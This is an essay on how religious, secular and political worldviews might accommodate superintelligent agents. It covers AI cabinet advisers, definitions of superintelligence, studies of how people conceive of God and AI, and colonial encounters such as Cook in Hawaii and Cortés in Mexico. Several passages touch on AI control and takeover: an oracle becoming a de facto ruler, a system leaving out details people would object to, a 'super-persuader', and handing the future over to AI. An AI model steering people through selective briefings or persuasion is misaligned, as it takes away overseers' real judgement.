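# How societies understand agents far more capable than humans

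## The question and the terms it needs

People in most known societies have described beings wiser or stronger than themselves: gods, angels, spirits, ancestors and, since the last century, machines. Yet their laws and governments mostly assume that humans are the most capable agents on earth. Humans sit in parliaments, answer to courts and sign treaties. Since the 1960s, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have discussed machines that would make this assumption false. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) warned that many customary assumptions in institutions, habits and norms might then stop applying, and that policymakers might face "fundamental worldview questions", including religious ones. They took the arrival of such machines as a premise and did not argue that it was likely. The same premise lets us ask whether existing religious, secular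 and political ideas could accommodate such agents.

### An adviser nobody can check

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System, though not a superhuman one, would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (The National, 2025) reports that the system would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies, analysing their decisions immediately.

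Suppose the cabinet asks a much stronger successor how to keep the country supplied with water for fifty years. It returns several thousand linked contracts, prices and building schedules, and warns that dropping any one part will spoil the rest. Government engineers examine a few pieces and find them sound, but no person or team can check the whole plan. The system's last three plans worked. The ministers now have to vote on this one, and how they should vote depends on what they take the system to be.

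If it is a tool, responsibility stays with whoever uses it. Albanian law treats the AI system Diella this way, although the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a cabinet minister in September 2025. *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (DW, 2025) reports that the constitution requires every minister to be a human being, and that the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for the virtual minister. This arrangement causes little difficulty as long as Diella is, in the words of an IT specialist whom DW interviewed, "just a chatbot". It causes more with the water plan, because a prime minister could not check the plan the way he could check a calculator, by redoing the sum. If he adopted it, he would answer for fifty years of consequences that he had no means of foreseeing, and voters could punish him for the outcome even though he had made no decision of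 his own for them to judge.

The Emirati government's answer is that the system is an adviser. In a statement the UAE Cabinet published as *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), the cabinet's secretary-general said that AI may inform decisions, but "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human". The British mathematician I. J. Good already expected machines to make useful political and economic suggestions in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He also observed that people tend to credit a machine with judgement when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision, and by that standard the water plan counts as judgement. But ministers are taking advice, rather than orders, only if they can refuse it for a reason. If they accept every plan because earlier plans worked, they still vote but no longer judge the plans. Rejecting one plan in five to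 show their independence is no better, since they cannot tell which one to reject. Patients also follow medical advice they cannot check, but they can ask a second doctor, and human examiners have tested both doctors. The cabinet would have to get its second opinion from another machine of the same sort.

Treating the system as a person raises the question of what it is owed. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wondered whether such a machine could feel pain and whether its owners should dismantle it once it became obsolete. People now debate such questions seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, a weekly commentary on the field, described a paper from the research group CAIS that called for "neutralization" of AIs, so that nobody would have grounds to say they deserved rights. He thought the proposal badly mistaken. A person can also take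 blame, but this does little to support the comparison with a prime minister, because a court has few ways to punish a program that its owners can copy and restore from a backup. Copying also creates a problem for elections. Bostrom and colleagues noted that if each digital mind gets one vote, whoever can pay for the most copies gains the most votes.

Neither government calls its machine a ruler, but a machine could become one without any change to a constitution. Bostrom sorted advanced AIs by how they act. An *oracle* only answers questions, a *genie* carries out one command and waits for the next, and a *sovereign* pursues long-range aims on its own. In his view, which Katja Grace (2014) summarised in *Superintelligence 15*, each type could more or less do the work of the others. An oracle is governing if its every answer becomes policy. Asking it to describe the results beforehand is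 a limited safeguard. Grace pointed out that a machine with a slightly wrong idea of what people value would have to fit a huge and complicated future into a short briefing, and might leave out the one detail they would object to without knowing it mattered to them. If the system does rule, people will ask what gives it the right, and whether they could take the power back. Mowshowitz reported that many people in the current debate reject "handoverism", the idea of giving the future over to AI, and that many also expect strong pressure towards it.

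### Six terms

An *agent* is something that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, guided by how it represents those surroundings. This definition does not require consciousness, though philosophers disagree about how much else agency requires. Good remarked in 1962 that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and a missile that tracks a target and corrects its course is a very simple agent. The cabinet's system is a less obvious case because it only answers questions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage Grace reproduced, held that even a question-answering machine needs goals, because to answer anything hard it must choose what to find out and how to think about it, and those choices must serve some goal.

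*Person* has a legal sense and a moral one. A *legal person* is anything the law treats as a holder of rights or duties, such as a shipping company. In the moral sense, a person is a being that has *moral status*, meaning it counts for its own sake, and that can answer for what it does. A newborn has moral status but cannot answer for anything, so it meets only the first condition. Hardly anyone thinks a shipping company has moral status, even though it can answer for its actions in court.

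A *worldview* is a society's shared picture of what exists, how beings rank and what each is entitled to. Its *ontology* is the part that says what kinds of things there are. An ontology that includes angels already has a kind for minds above human ones. Someone whose ontology holds only people, animals and artefacts must classify the cabinet's system as an artefact or add a new kind. *Conceptual disruption* occurs when no concept fits a new case, or when several fit but conflict, and it makes public debate worse.

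*Sovereignty* is final authority to make and enforce decisions within a territory. *Legitimate authority* is power held by someone with a right to rule. A junta may be sovereign for decades without that right. Bostrom uses "sovereign" differently, for a kind of AI that need not govern anyone. Grace observed that an AI that worked in an office and never took over the world would count as one.

*Public reason* is the requirement that those who hold political power justify its use by reasons all reasonable citizens could accept. The American philosopher John Rawls gave the idea its best-known form. A minister who defends a water plan by citing a revelation fails the requirement, because citizens of other faiths have no reason to accept the revelation. The justification "the system recommended it" does not depend on a particular faith, but no citizen can examine the basis for the recommendation.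 It is unclear whether a record of good results can make up for that.

### What it means to exceed human intelligence

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Those activities include designing machines, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His definition does not quite establish this, since each round of improvement might be harder than the last. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which means people would depend on the machine itself to learn how to control it.

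In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that far outdoes human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows for a few weak spots, and the definition doesn't require a machine, so an enhanced biological mind could qualify. Yudkowsky's definition in *Superintelligent* (2016) requires a system to beat all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain, except where it already performs as well as possible, as in noughts and crosses. Superiority in one field is not enough under either definition, so a pocket calculator does not qualify.

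A mind could get this far ahead in more than one way. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, set out the three that Bostrom distinguished.

The simplest kind of greater capability is speed. A system that thinks as a person does, but a thousand times faster, does about four years' work in one working day. Electronic components could allow much greater speedups, since by Bostrom's figures they run about ten million times faster than neurons.

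Software could also far exceed human abilities through numbers, because it can copy itself and divide up a task. Any large company already outdoes its individual members, so *Collective superintelligence*, an online wiki entry by Leo and Pablo, requires a collective to vastly outperform every existing cognitive system, presumably including organisations. Extra minds also help less than extra speed on tasks that do not divide well. Grace gave the example of finding a fact on the internet, which a person working at ten times normal speed would do ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would do only a bit sooner. A commenter on her summary argued that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing, because by his own unpublished counts, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Other readers replied that earlier scientists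 had made the easy discoveries, and the counts don't show who was right. In any case, copies of one program might share goals and memories, which human researchers do not.

The last is quality, a better kind of thinking. The usual comparison is with other animals. A dog could not understand the terms of a mortgage, however much extra time it had.

Each of these produces a *capability asymmetry*, a gap in ability between two parties, but "nobody can check the plan" means something different in each case. If the cabinet's system is only fast, an engineer could follow any single step, but there are too many to check. If it is many copies, separate teams can verify separate parts, but no one understands how the parts fit together. If it thinks better than people do, some steps will make no sense to anyone, however long they study them, and hiring more engineers will not help.

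### How capable AI systems are in late 2026

The strongest AI systems can now do some intellectual work that very few humans, if any, could do. On 21 November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. Two days later, *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reported that mathematicians were still scrutinising the proof, though *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) soon treated it as settled. Alexandr Wang, who is Meta's chief AI officer and runs a laboratory with superintelligence in its name, told his followers that AI now needs practical know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, rather than more intelligence, to far surpass people in every field. Performance also remains uneven. Mowshowitz, who is no sceptic, found AI systems still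 "remarkably bad" at writing. General superintelligence is therefore still a projection. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggested that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but added that they might not.

Expert forecasts range from 2027, the earliest date in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), to the second half of the century. The later dates come from older surveys cited by Bostrom and colleagues, in which experts thought human-level machines more likely than not by 2050 or 2060 and gave a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that. In 1962, Good guessed 1978.

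The Riemann proof is also the closest real case to the water plan. According to Mowshowitz, it was first 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. At one line a second, eight hours a day, a person would need about twenty months to read the long version and under three days to read the short one. Mathematicians can trust a proof that nobody has read through if they agree on what it should prove and trust the checking program. Ministers have no such program for a water plan, and they may well disagree about what the plan is for.

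### A test for worldviews

A worldview *accommodates* a far more capable agent if it lets people recognise the agent, predict what it will do, say what they and the agent owe each other, and say who may command whom. This test is specific to this report, which uses it to compare traditions that otherwise share little vocabulary.

Recognition can fail in either direction. Diella has a face, a voice and a folk costume, but apparently not much of a mind. Bostrom and colleagues worried about the reverse, a mind running inside a processor with no expression or cry to alert anyone. A worldview also needs to help people predict what the agent is after and what it will refuse to do. It cannot be expected to predict the agent's exact moves, since a person who could foresee those would be about as capable as the agent. Similarly, a weak chess player cannot guess a grandmaster's next move but can guess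 who will win.

The third part covers both the agent's duties and its claims, because neither can be inferred from the other. On the question of command, it is not enough to record that people agreed to an arrangement. Bostrom and colleagues imagined a "super-persuader" able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, and consent given to such a machine would show very little.

A worldview can pass on only some of the four counts. The Emirati formula, for example, is clear about command but does not address whether anyone could ever owe the system anything. Even a creed that required people to worship and obey the machine and promised them rain in return would pass on all four, so passing does not mean the answers are good.

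## Experiments on how people picture minds greater than their own

Because no superintelligence exists, psychologists have asked people about gods, robots, chatbots and life on other planets instead. Gods are the most useful stand-ins because many believers explicitly describe a god's mind as free of human limits, and researchers can compare that description with how the same people reason about the god. The comparison matters for prediction, the second part of the test for worldviews. A worldview that describes a superhuman agent accurately may still be little help if people forget the description when they predict what the agent will do.

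### A God who answers one prayer at a time

Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, compared what university students said about God with what they remembered of stories about God. The first round had 52 volunteers aged 17 to 28, of several religions or none, split into three groups. Those who did not believe in God answered as if God existed.

On a questionnaire, 17 of the 18 students who completed it said that God knows everything, reads minds and can do many mental tasks at once. Nobody said that God is in one place at a time. The same students listened to eight short stories. In one, a boy swimming in a river gets his leg trapped between two rocks and prays. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, but soon pushes a rock aside and frees him. After a few unrelated questions, the students had about two seconds to decide whether each of several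 statements had appeared in the story. One statement was that God had just finished answering another prayer when he helped the boy. This was not in the story, and a God who can do many things at once could have answered both prayers at the same time.

Students wrongly accepted 61% of statements that gave God human limits, but made mistakes on only 14% of the plain facts. They remembered a God who moved from place to place, attended to one thing at a time and could not hear two birds singing over the noise of a jet.

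The correct answer to every statement about God was "no", so a student who tended to answer "yes" would have seemed to believe in a humanlike God. Barrett and Keil therefore asked 13 other students to retell four of the stories in their own words instead of judging statements. Half of the 52 retellings added human limits that the originals lacked ("The noise was so loud God couldn't hear the birds"), and two added a reminder that God has no such limits.

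One group of 15 students heard the stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a supercomputer that the United Nations has built by the year 4093. Uncomp has microscopic sensors on every square centimetre of the earth and no central processor, and it reads minds and works in many places at once. The students scored almost perfectly on a quiz about this description. They then accepted about half of the humanlike statements, and some remembered Uncomp moving, although they had just learned that it cannot. The group was small and the machine fictional, but this experiment comes closer than any other in this section to testing how people reason about a superintelligence. Ministers could make the same mistake with the water-planning system, reading in a briefing that it runs as thousands of copies and then arguing about it as if it were one adviser with a single train of thought.

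### Whether the stories caused the errors

The students may have understood the stories correctly. Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts*, pointed to the wording of the river story: "Though God was answering another prayer in another part of the world". "Though" makes sense only if being busy far away would normally delay God, and "before long" also suggests a delay. Verbs such as "listened" and "enjoyed" suggest a humanlike character. On this view, the students inferred what any competent reader would, and their own idea of God had little influence on their reading.

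Barrett and Keil had tried to rule this out with a second study, in which 81 students could keep the text in front of them and take as long as they liked. They scored each student's accuracy about the main character as a share of that student's accuracy about plain facts, so 100% meant no extra errors about the character. The average was 62% when the character was God and 46% when it was Superman. Students told to think of God as "radically different from a human" did no better, averaging 56%. But when three invented beings with godlike powers took the role, the average rose to 92%. Barrett and Keil concluded that the stories alone did not cause the errors, so the students must already have thought of God as humanlike.

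Westh replied that students reading about the invented beings could also consult a written description of the beings' powers at any point. This gave them a strong cue against the humanlike reading, while students reading about God had only the story. Students who first rated God's powers on a questionnaire scored 77%, as expected if a questionnaire is a weaker cue than a description. Westh suggested rewriting the stories without the loaded words, though he expected some of the effect to remain.

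The second study also counts against a popular explanation of the result, that people fall back on a humanlike God when they have to think fast, because these students had plenty of time and still pictured God as humanlike. Westh thought storytelling itself encourages humanlike gods. The Maasai of Kenya and Tanzania, for example, tell myths in which their god EnkAi lives among people, but their hymns identify him with the sky or the earth. If Westh is right, people who learn about AI mostly through stories will picture it as more human than people who learn about it from technical descriptions.

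Later experiments did not use stories. In *How the mind builds evolutionarily new concepts*, Barlev (2017) asked Christians to judge single sentences true or false. Some sentences, such as "God has beliefs that are true", get the same answer whether one thinks of God as a person or follows Christian teaching. Others get conflicting answers, such as "All beliefs God has are true", which is correct doctrine but would be false of any human. Participants were slower and less accurate on the conflicting sentences. The difference did not appear when the sentences were about a priest, so awkward phrasing cannot explain it.

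In *Representational coexistence in the God concept* (2018), Barlev, Mermelstein and German then asked whether a lifetime of belief removes the conflict. They tested Christians aged 18 to 87, most of them Roman Catholics. According to the Psychonomic Society's summary, *God is human-like*, participants were 7% less accurate on conflicting sentences such as "God can hear what I say to myself" than on matching ones such as "God can hear what I say out loud". They were also slower, and neither gap narrowed with age. Three participants had master's degrees in theology and had taught religion. All three were slower on the conflicting sentences, and two made more errors.

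A 7% effect is much smaller than the errors in the story task. The two measures differ, but the contrast suggests Westh was at least partly right about the stories. Still, believers seem to keep the humanlike picture alongside the doctrine, and decades of practice do not remove it. These participants were all Christians, although Westh notes that Barrett also got results like his first ones from Hindus.

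### Why remembered gods are mostly human

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer proposed an explanation for why gods tend to look like this. People sort things into basic kinds, such as persons, animals and objects, and have expectations about each kind. They expect a person to have a body, want things, remember and be capable of taking offense. Boyer argued that religious ideas spread when they break one or two of these expectations and keep the rest. Other researchers call the result a *minimally counterintuitive* agent. A ghost passes through walls, which makes it worth talking about, but it still has wishes and grudges, so anyone can work out how it might behave. Boyer's examples included the *bekong*, the ancestral ghosts of the Fang people of Cameroon.

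A mind that breaks most expectations about minds is much harder to pass on. If it exists outside time, has no wants and never learns anything because it already knows everything, a storyteller can infer almost nothing about what it will do next. *Cognitive Templates for Religious Concepts* (Boyer and Ramble, 2001) tested part of the theory with invented material in France, Gabon and Nepal. People were better at recalling items that broke an expectation about a whole kind of thing than items that broke a more specific expectation.

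Barrett and Keil pointed out that the theory has trouble with the God of Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Theologians generally deny that God belongs to any natural kind, so it is unclear which expectations God could break. Barrett and Keil's own results suggest a solution, because if ordinary believers picture God as a person with extra powers, the theory applies to their idea of God, whatever theologians teach.

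Another anthropologist, Stewart Guthrie, traced religion to a bias in perception. People see living and humanlike things everywhere because overlooking a bear can be fatal, while mistaking a boulder for one does little harm. Westh observed that such a bias would help survival only if people dropped their false alarms quickly, as they usually do. The bias may explain why someone suspects an unseen agent, but not why a society keeps believing in one for a thousand years.

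Boyer's theory is about which ideas people remember, so it predicts how people will picture a superintelligence but not what one would be like. The idea of a brilliant person without a body should survive retelling better than the idea of a system with no single point of view, even if the second is more accurate. People who use an AI system every day can notice when it behaves unlike a person and revise their picture of it, which they cannot do with a god. They would have less opportunity to do so with a system whose work they could not follow.

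### Minds that act and minds that feel

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner asked which mental capacities people attribute to different beings. In an online survey, about 2,400 people compared thirteen characters two at a time, judging, for example, which was better able to feel pain or to plan. The characters included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God, an adult human and a sociable robot called Kismet.

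Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation. *Experience* covers capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and joy. *Agency* covers self-control, memory, planning and moral judgement, which is more than this report's definition of an agent requires. Adult humans scored high on both. God scored high on agency and very low on experience. The robot scored low on experience and in the middle on agency.

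Respondents were more willing to punish characters they saw as having more agency, and more reluctant to harm those they saw as having more experience. If people came to see a superintelligence as these respondents saw God, they would hold it responsible for what it did but feel little concern about what others did to it. Their attitudes would not settle whether it could suffer.

God's low score for experience fits Shtulman and Lindeman's (2016) finding in *Attributes of God* that participants gave God more psychological properties than bodily ones. Barlev, however, found the same kind of conflict over God's physical properties as over God's mind, and concluded that Christians picture God as an embodied person. The methods may explain part of the disagreement, since deciding which properties God could have encourages people to reflect, while a delay in answering can reveal a picture they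 would correct on reflection.

Kismet could move its face and babble but could not hold a conversation, so its scores are weak evidence of how people see present AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 3,500 American adults from 2021 and 2023. By 2023, one in five believed that some existing AI system was sentient, meaning able to feel, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI if it existed. Many people therefore no longer take it for granted that machines cannot feel. The survey also found that 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, but this policy preference shows little about what kind of mind they imagined.

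### Whether belief in God makes people trust machines

If people think of gods and advanced machines in similar ways, religious belief might affect how they take a machine's advice. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported eight experiments with a total of 2,462 participants. People who had just been thinking about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendation about food, investment funds, dental procedures and other matters. The researchers proposed that thinking about God made people feel small, which reminded them that humans make mistakes, so they relied less on human advisers. They did not attribute the effect to AI seeming godlike, and when they tested whether God and AI seem mysterious in the same way, they found no support for that explanation. They also found a matching pattern in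 data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of automated financial advisers.

The experimental result has not replicated well. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments but not the other three, following the original procedures closely. For four of the five, FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry on *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 between the reminder of God and reliance on AI. A correlation of 0.03 means the reminder accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation in people's answers. Moore and colleagues could not identify why the effects had vanished. Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, proposed that the effect depends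 on how well participants follow the instruction to think about God and on what they already think of AI.

That could be true, but an effect so sensitive to conditions would tell us little about how a religious public would respond to an AI adviser. Reminders of God have failed to produce a predicted effect before. Nine studies had supported the claim that such reminders make people take more risks, but *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two large replications, with 1,104 participants, and neither supported it.

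Surveys of existing beliefs avoid the problem of reminders, though they cannot establish causes. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, questioned 695 Americans in two studies, both with hypotheses registered in advance. More religious people asked chatbots for moral advice more often. They also sought moral advice more often from all sorts of other sources, including ones with no connection to religion or AI, and this general habit accounted for most of the link. Seeing chatbots as moral authorities was the second-largest factor. The researchers had noted that chatbots, like gods, lack a body, seem to know nearly everything and are available at any hour for a private conversation, but these parallels were not the main explanation. More than half of the participants were Christian and each study had only four Muslims, so the finding may not apply to other faiths.

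By contrast, *God or the machine* (2026) reports two studies, one of them with 411 religious Americans, that linked stronger religiosity to more negative attitudes to AI. Possible reasons included an aversion to "playing God" and the belief that God made humans in his own image. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because somebody can disapprove of AI in general and still ask a chatbot whether to forgive a brother. AI may also influence religion. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, had 1,400 people read about advances in either AI or other sciences, and reading about AI lowered religious conviction more.

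All of these studies concern AI whose advice people can ignore and can often check against experience or a friend's opinion. Consulting a chatbot about a quarrel does not show that a person would let a machine govern. The results are better evidence about who will consult the next generation of AI advisers than about who would accept the authority of a superintelligence.

### What people expect from the discovery of extraterrestrial life

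Extraterrestrials offer a third comparison because they are neither sacred nor manufactured. The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters surveyed more than 1,300 people, mostly religious, to test the common claim that discovering intelligent life elsewhere would throw religion into crisis. He discussed the results in *The Implications of the Discovery of Extra-Terrestrial Life for Religion* (2011). Few believers in any tradition expected a crisis in their own faith, though believers worried somewhat more about other people's faiths. Respondents without a religion were much more likely than believers to predict trouble for the world's religions. Because the participants were volunteers, the survey is better evidence of how these groups differed than of what the public as a whole thinks.

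In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (2018), Kwon, Michael Varnum and colleagues found a similar gap for a much smaller discovery, extraterrestrial microbes. They asked 501 people to write about how they and humanity would react to the news, and used a program to count the positive and negative words. Both forecasts were more positive than negative, but people expected to react more positively than humanity would. Another 256 people read real newspaper reports, either of a claim that a Martian meteorite contained fossil microbes or of the creation of synthetic life in a laboratory. They responded more positively to the Martian microbes than to the synthetic life.

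Neither study put respondents in the position of a weaker party, because microbes cannot outwit people and the civilisation in Peters's question was on another planet. A superintelligence would be man-made and nearby, and the cooler response to synthetic life is a reason to expect less enthusiasm for a superintelligence than for Martian fossils. The gap between how people expect themselves and others to react may carry over more easily, since it appeared with both microbes and civilisations. If most people think that they would stay calm but others would not, officials may withhold news of a very capable machine to prevent a panic, even though few citizens expect to panic themselves.

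## Historical encounters with far more powerful strangers

Unlike the people in those studies, who only imagined a stronger party, many societies in the Americas and the Pacific met one when European ships arrived with guns and steel. It is hard to know how they understood the strangers, because Europeans wrote most of the early accounts and most indigenous ones date from decades later, after conquest or conversion. The claim that people took the Europeans for gods is the most famous and among the most disputed.

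### Captain Cook and the god Lono

The British explorer James Cook arrived off the island of Hawaii in November 1778 and landed at Kealakekua Bay in January 1779. Times Higher Education recounts that his visit coincided with the Makahiki, a festival of renewal in which the exiled god Lono returns. Priests carried around the island an image of Lono, a tall pole with a crosspiece hung with white cloth. Cook left as the festival ended, but a storm damaged a mast and he came back within days, when Lono should have been gone. After Hawaiians took one of his boats, he tried to take their ruler, Kalaniopu'u, hostage, and they killed him.

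The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in *Captain Cook at Hawaii* (1989) that Hawaiians recognised Cook as one of the bodies the god Lono could take, but did not mistake him for the god himself. His best evidence is a rite of 17 January 1779, which Lieutenant James King took part in and described. King and a priest named Koah held Cook's arms outstretched, like the crosspiece of Lono's image. A procession brought baked pig and coconuts, and the crowd answered each prayer with "Erono". A priest rubbed Cook's face and arms with chewed coconut, and Koah offered him pork, which Cook could not swallow because Koah had just handled a rotting pig. Sahlins compared this with accounts by two Hawaiians, Kelou Kamakau and John Papa I'i, of how chiefs welcomed the image of Lono on its festival tour. They described the same chanted exchange, coconut ointment and feeding, with the man who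 carried the image eating on its behalf. Both had seen the festival before the chiefs abolished the old religion in 1819.

Sahlins also collected reports from later ships. Soon after Cook's death, priests of Lono asked the British when he would return and what he would do to them. In 1791 Hawaiians told the trader James Colnett that Cook had caused two volcanic eruptions, and asked how long he would stay angry. A visitor in 1806 learned that Hawaiians carried Cook's bones around in a yearly procession. Missionaries could not have planted these stories, because they did not arrive until 1820. But Hawaiians could turn a dead chief into a god, so the reports are weaker evidence of what they thought of Cook while he was alive.

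Gananath Obeyesekere, a Sri Lankan anthropologist at Princeton, rejected the claim that Hawaiians took Cook for a god in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992). In Borofsky's summary (*Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins*, 1997), he argued that Europeans invented this story, while Hawaiians saw Cook as a chief, named him Lono and dealt with him as shrewdly as Europeans would have done. Obeyesekere trusted the shipboard journals more than the official edition of the voyage, whose readers already expected natives to worship explorers. He also distrusted Hawaiian histories written under missionary guidance. In a comment on Borofsky's article, he cited the historian William Hamlin, who found that nearly every Renaissance traveller to "savage" lands claimed to have been received as a god. Francis Drake reported that the Miwok of California insisted his men were gods, though he did not know their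 language.

The Hawaiian artist and historian Herb Kawainui Kane, commenting on the same article, suggested a practical motive for the welcome. Kalaniopu'u had failed in four campaigns against the island of Maui, and Pacific chiefs often asked European captains to bring their guns to a local war. A lavish welcome would have put Cook in Kalaniopu'u's debt. Kane added that a resident high chief also held the title Lono, and that commoners prostrated themselves before him too.

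Sahlins replied in *How "Natives" Think* (1995) that Obeyesekere, in the name of defending Hawaiians, had replaced their ideas with European common sense and treated their recorded words as really those of white editors. Borofsky checked both men's claims against the published sources and found Obeyesekere much less careful, sometimes attributing to Sahlins the opposite of what he had written. Borofsky also asked why, if the British brought this myth with them, they never reported it of Cook anywhere else in Polynesia. Obeyesekere answered that only Hawaiians had prostrated themselves before Cook and called him Lono, which the British then misread as worship. He may be right, but he concedes that Hawaiians did something unusual for Cook, which still needs to be explained in terms of Hawaiian culture.

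Sahlins is more convincing about the January rite, but that does not show what Hawaiians in general believed. The priests of Lono fed and supported the British throughout, while the warrior chiefs bargained hard. Commoners prostrated themselves before Cook, but chiefs did not. Borofsky concluded that the dispute over Cook's status was mainly among Hawaiians, and that the priests of Lono had the best claim to settle it, though not everyone deferred to them.

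The English word "god" adds to the confusion. Kane defined the Hawaiian word, *akua*, as a being of immense power within nature, either an invisible spirit or a living person. Valerio Valeri, a specialist in Hawaiian religion whom Borofsky quotes, thought one had to choose between Cook the chief and Cook the god only if one brought in a foreign idea of divinity. The killing of Cook doesn't prove that Hawaiians had thought him merely human, either. A contributor to *Book Review Forum*, a set of responses to Obeyesekere, pointed out that Polynesians often insulted their gods and that the Makahiki required it. Hawaiians could easily place Cook because they ranked both chiefs and gods among the highest beings, but this did not settle whether a chief had to obey him.

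### Cortés and Quetzalcoatl

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about five hundred men. Two years later he and a much larger force of indigenous allies took Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Mexica, or Aztecs. In the familiar story, their ruler Moctezuma gave way because he took Cortés for Quetzalcoatl, a god who had promised to return from the east.

The literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov built *The Conquest of America* (1982) around a version of this story. He denied that the Mexica were naturally inferior, and noted that they learned Spanish faster than the Spaniards learned their language. But he thought the Spaniards were better at using signs to influence other people. The Spaniards asked what to do next, while the Mexica consulted gods and omens to learn what was happening. He thought this left the Mexica poor at improvising, and that their belief that the Spaniards were gods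 paralysed them.

The claim that people in Mexico took Cortés for a god comes from late sources. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, points out that Cortés never made it in his letters, the only surviving documents certainly written by a participant at the time. Cortés's former chaplain, who had never been to Mexico, was one of the first writers to print it, in 1552. The full story of Quetzalcoatl's return first appears in the Florentine Codex, which the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with indigenous assistants and edited in the 1560s. Townsend bases this on the work of Susan Gillespie, who examined every sixteenth-century text that mentions the god. Earlier texts contain scattered parts of the story, such as an exiled human ruler with a different name.

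The story also fits badly with events. The Codex describes an earlier Spanish captain who landed in 1518 as Quetzalcoatl too, which makes it less significant that Cortés arrived in the prophesied year. Cholula, the one city in the empire where Quetzalcoatl was prominent, was also the only one to mount a concerted attack on Cortés as he marched inland.

Both sides had reasons to say that the Mexica took Cortés for a god. Sahagún's assistants came from families of priests and nobles, whom others could blame for failing to foresee the invasion, and a prophecy cleared them. Cortés needed a willing surrender, because the Spanish king could lawfully annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war. The historian Matthew Restall attacked the legend in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) and argued in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) that Moctezuma never surrendered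 at their first meeting. The writer Anna Della Subin, quoted in Mexico News Daily's *Did the Mexica consider Hernán Cortés a god?*, found the same use of such stories from Columbus to Pizarro.

The Mexica and their neighbours did, however, call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". Townsend argues that the word could also mean a powerful, capricious being or a person who impersonated a deity in a ceremony. Cortés once sent a scarred, lame, one-eyed musketeer to help some allies against the Mexica, and the allies announced that they were bringing a *teotl* to kill their enemies. They apparently saw him as a frightening ally rather than someone to worship. The Mexica and their neighbours also needed a name for the newcomers, because their usual labels, which gave a person's town or office, did not fit men from an unknown place.

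Some first impressions lasted only days. The friar Motolinía wrote that people in the first villages took a horse and its rider for one creature, then saw their mistake and called the horse a deer. Moctezuma kept watchers on the coast after the first sighting of a Spanish ship in 1517, and when Cortés landed he sent painters to record the numbers of men, "deer" and boats. Townsend thinks Moctezuma let the Spaniards into the capital because he knew they won battles in the open field, and a fight with heavy losses near the capital would have encouraged his subject towns to rebel.

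The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica, fought Cortés briefly, then became his most important allies after he had burned more than ten of their villages. The alliance gave them a partner against Tenochtitlan. Other towns kept reconsidering which side to support. Many allies withdrew after the Mexica captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards, but by Cortés's account they came back once a ship had arrived with powder and crossbows.

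Townsend's critics think she makes the Mexica too secular. Reviewing her later book *Fifth Sun*, Carrasco complained that she says more about Moctezuma's zoo than about the great temple at the centre of the capital, the subject of over 1,200 publications. According to a review, Heep's *How Did the “White” God Come to Mexico?* (2021) argues that Mexica rulers had reshaped Quetzalcoatl before the conquest to present themselves as his descendants and embodiments. If so, the god was part of their politics in 1519, but that would not show that anyone identified him with Cortés. The case against the legend rests on the dates of the texts, which neither criticism changes.

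### The Crow after the buffalo

Hawaiians and Mexica argued about what the strangers were. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear asked what happens when the weaker side's own way of life stops making sense. The book begins from a remark by Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow nation in what is now Montana: "After this nothing happened." He was referring to the disappearance of the buffalo, and he would not speak of the years that followed when he told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman, who published it in 1930.

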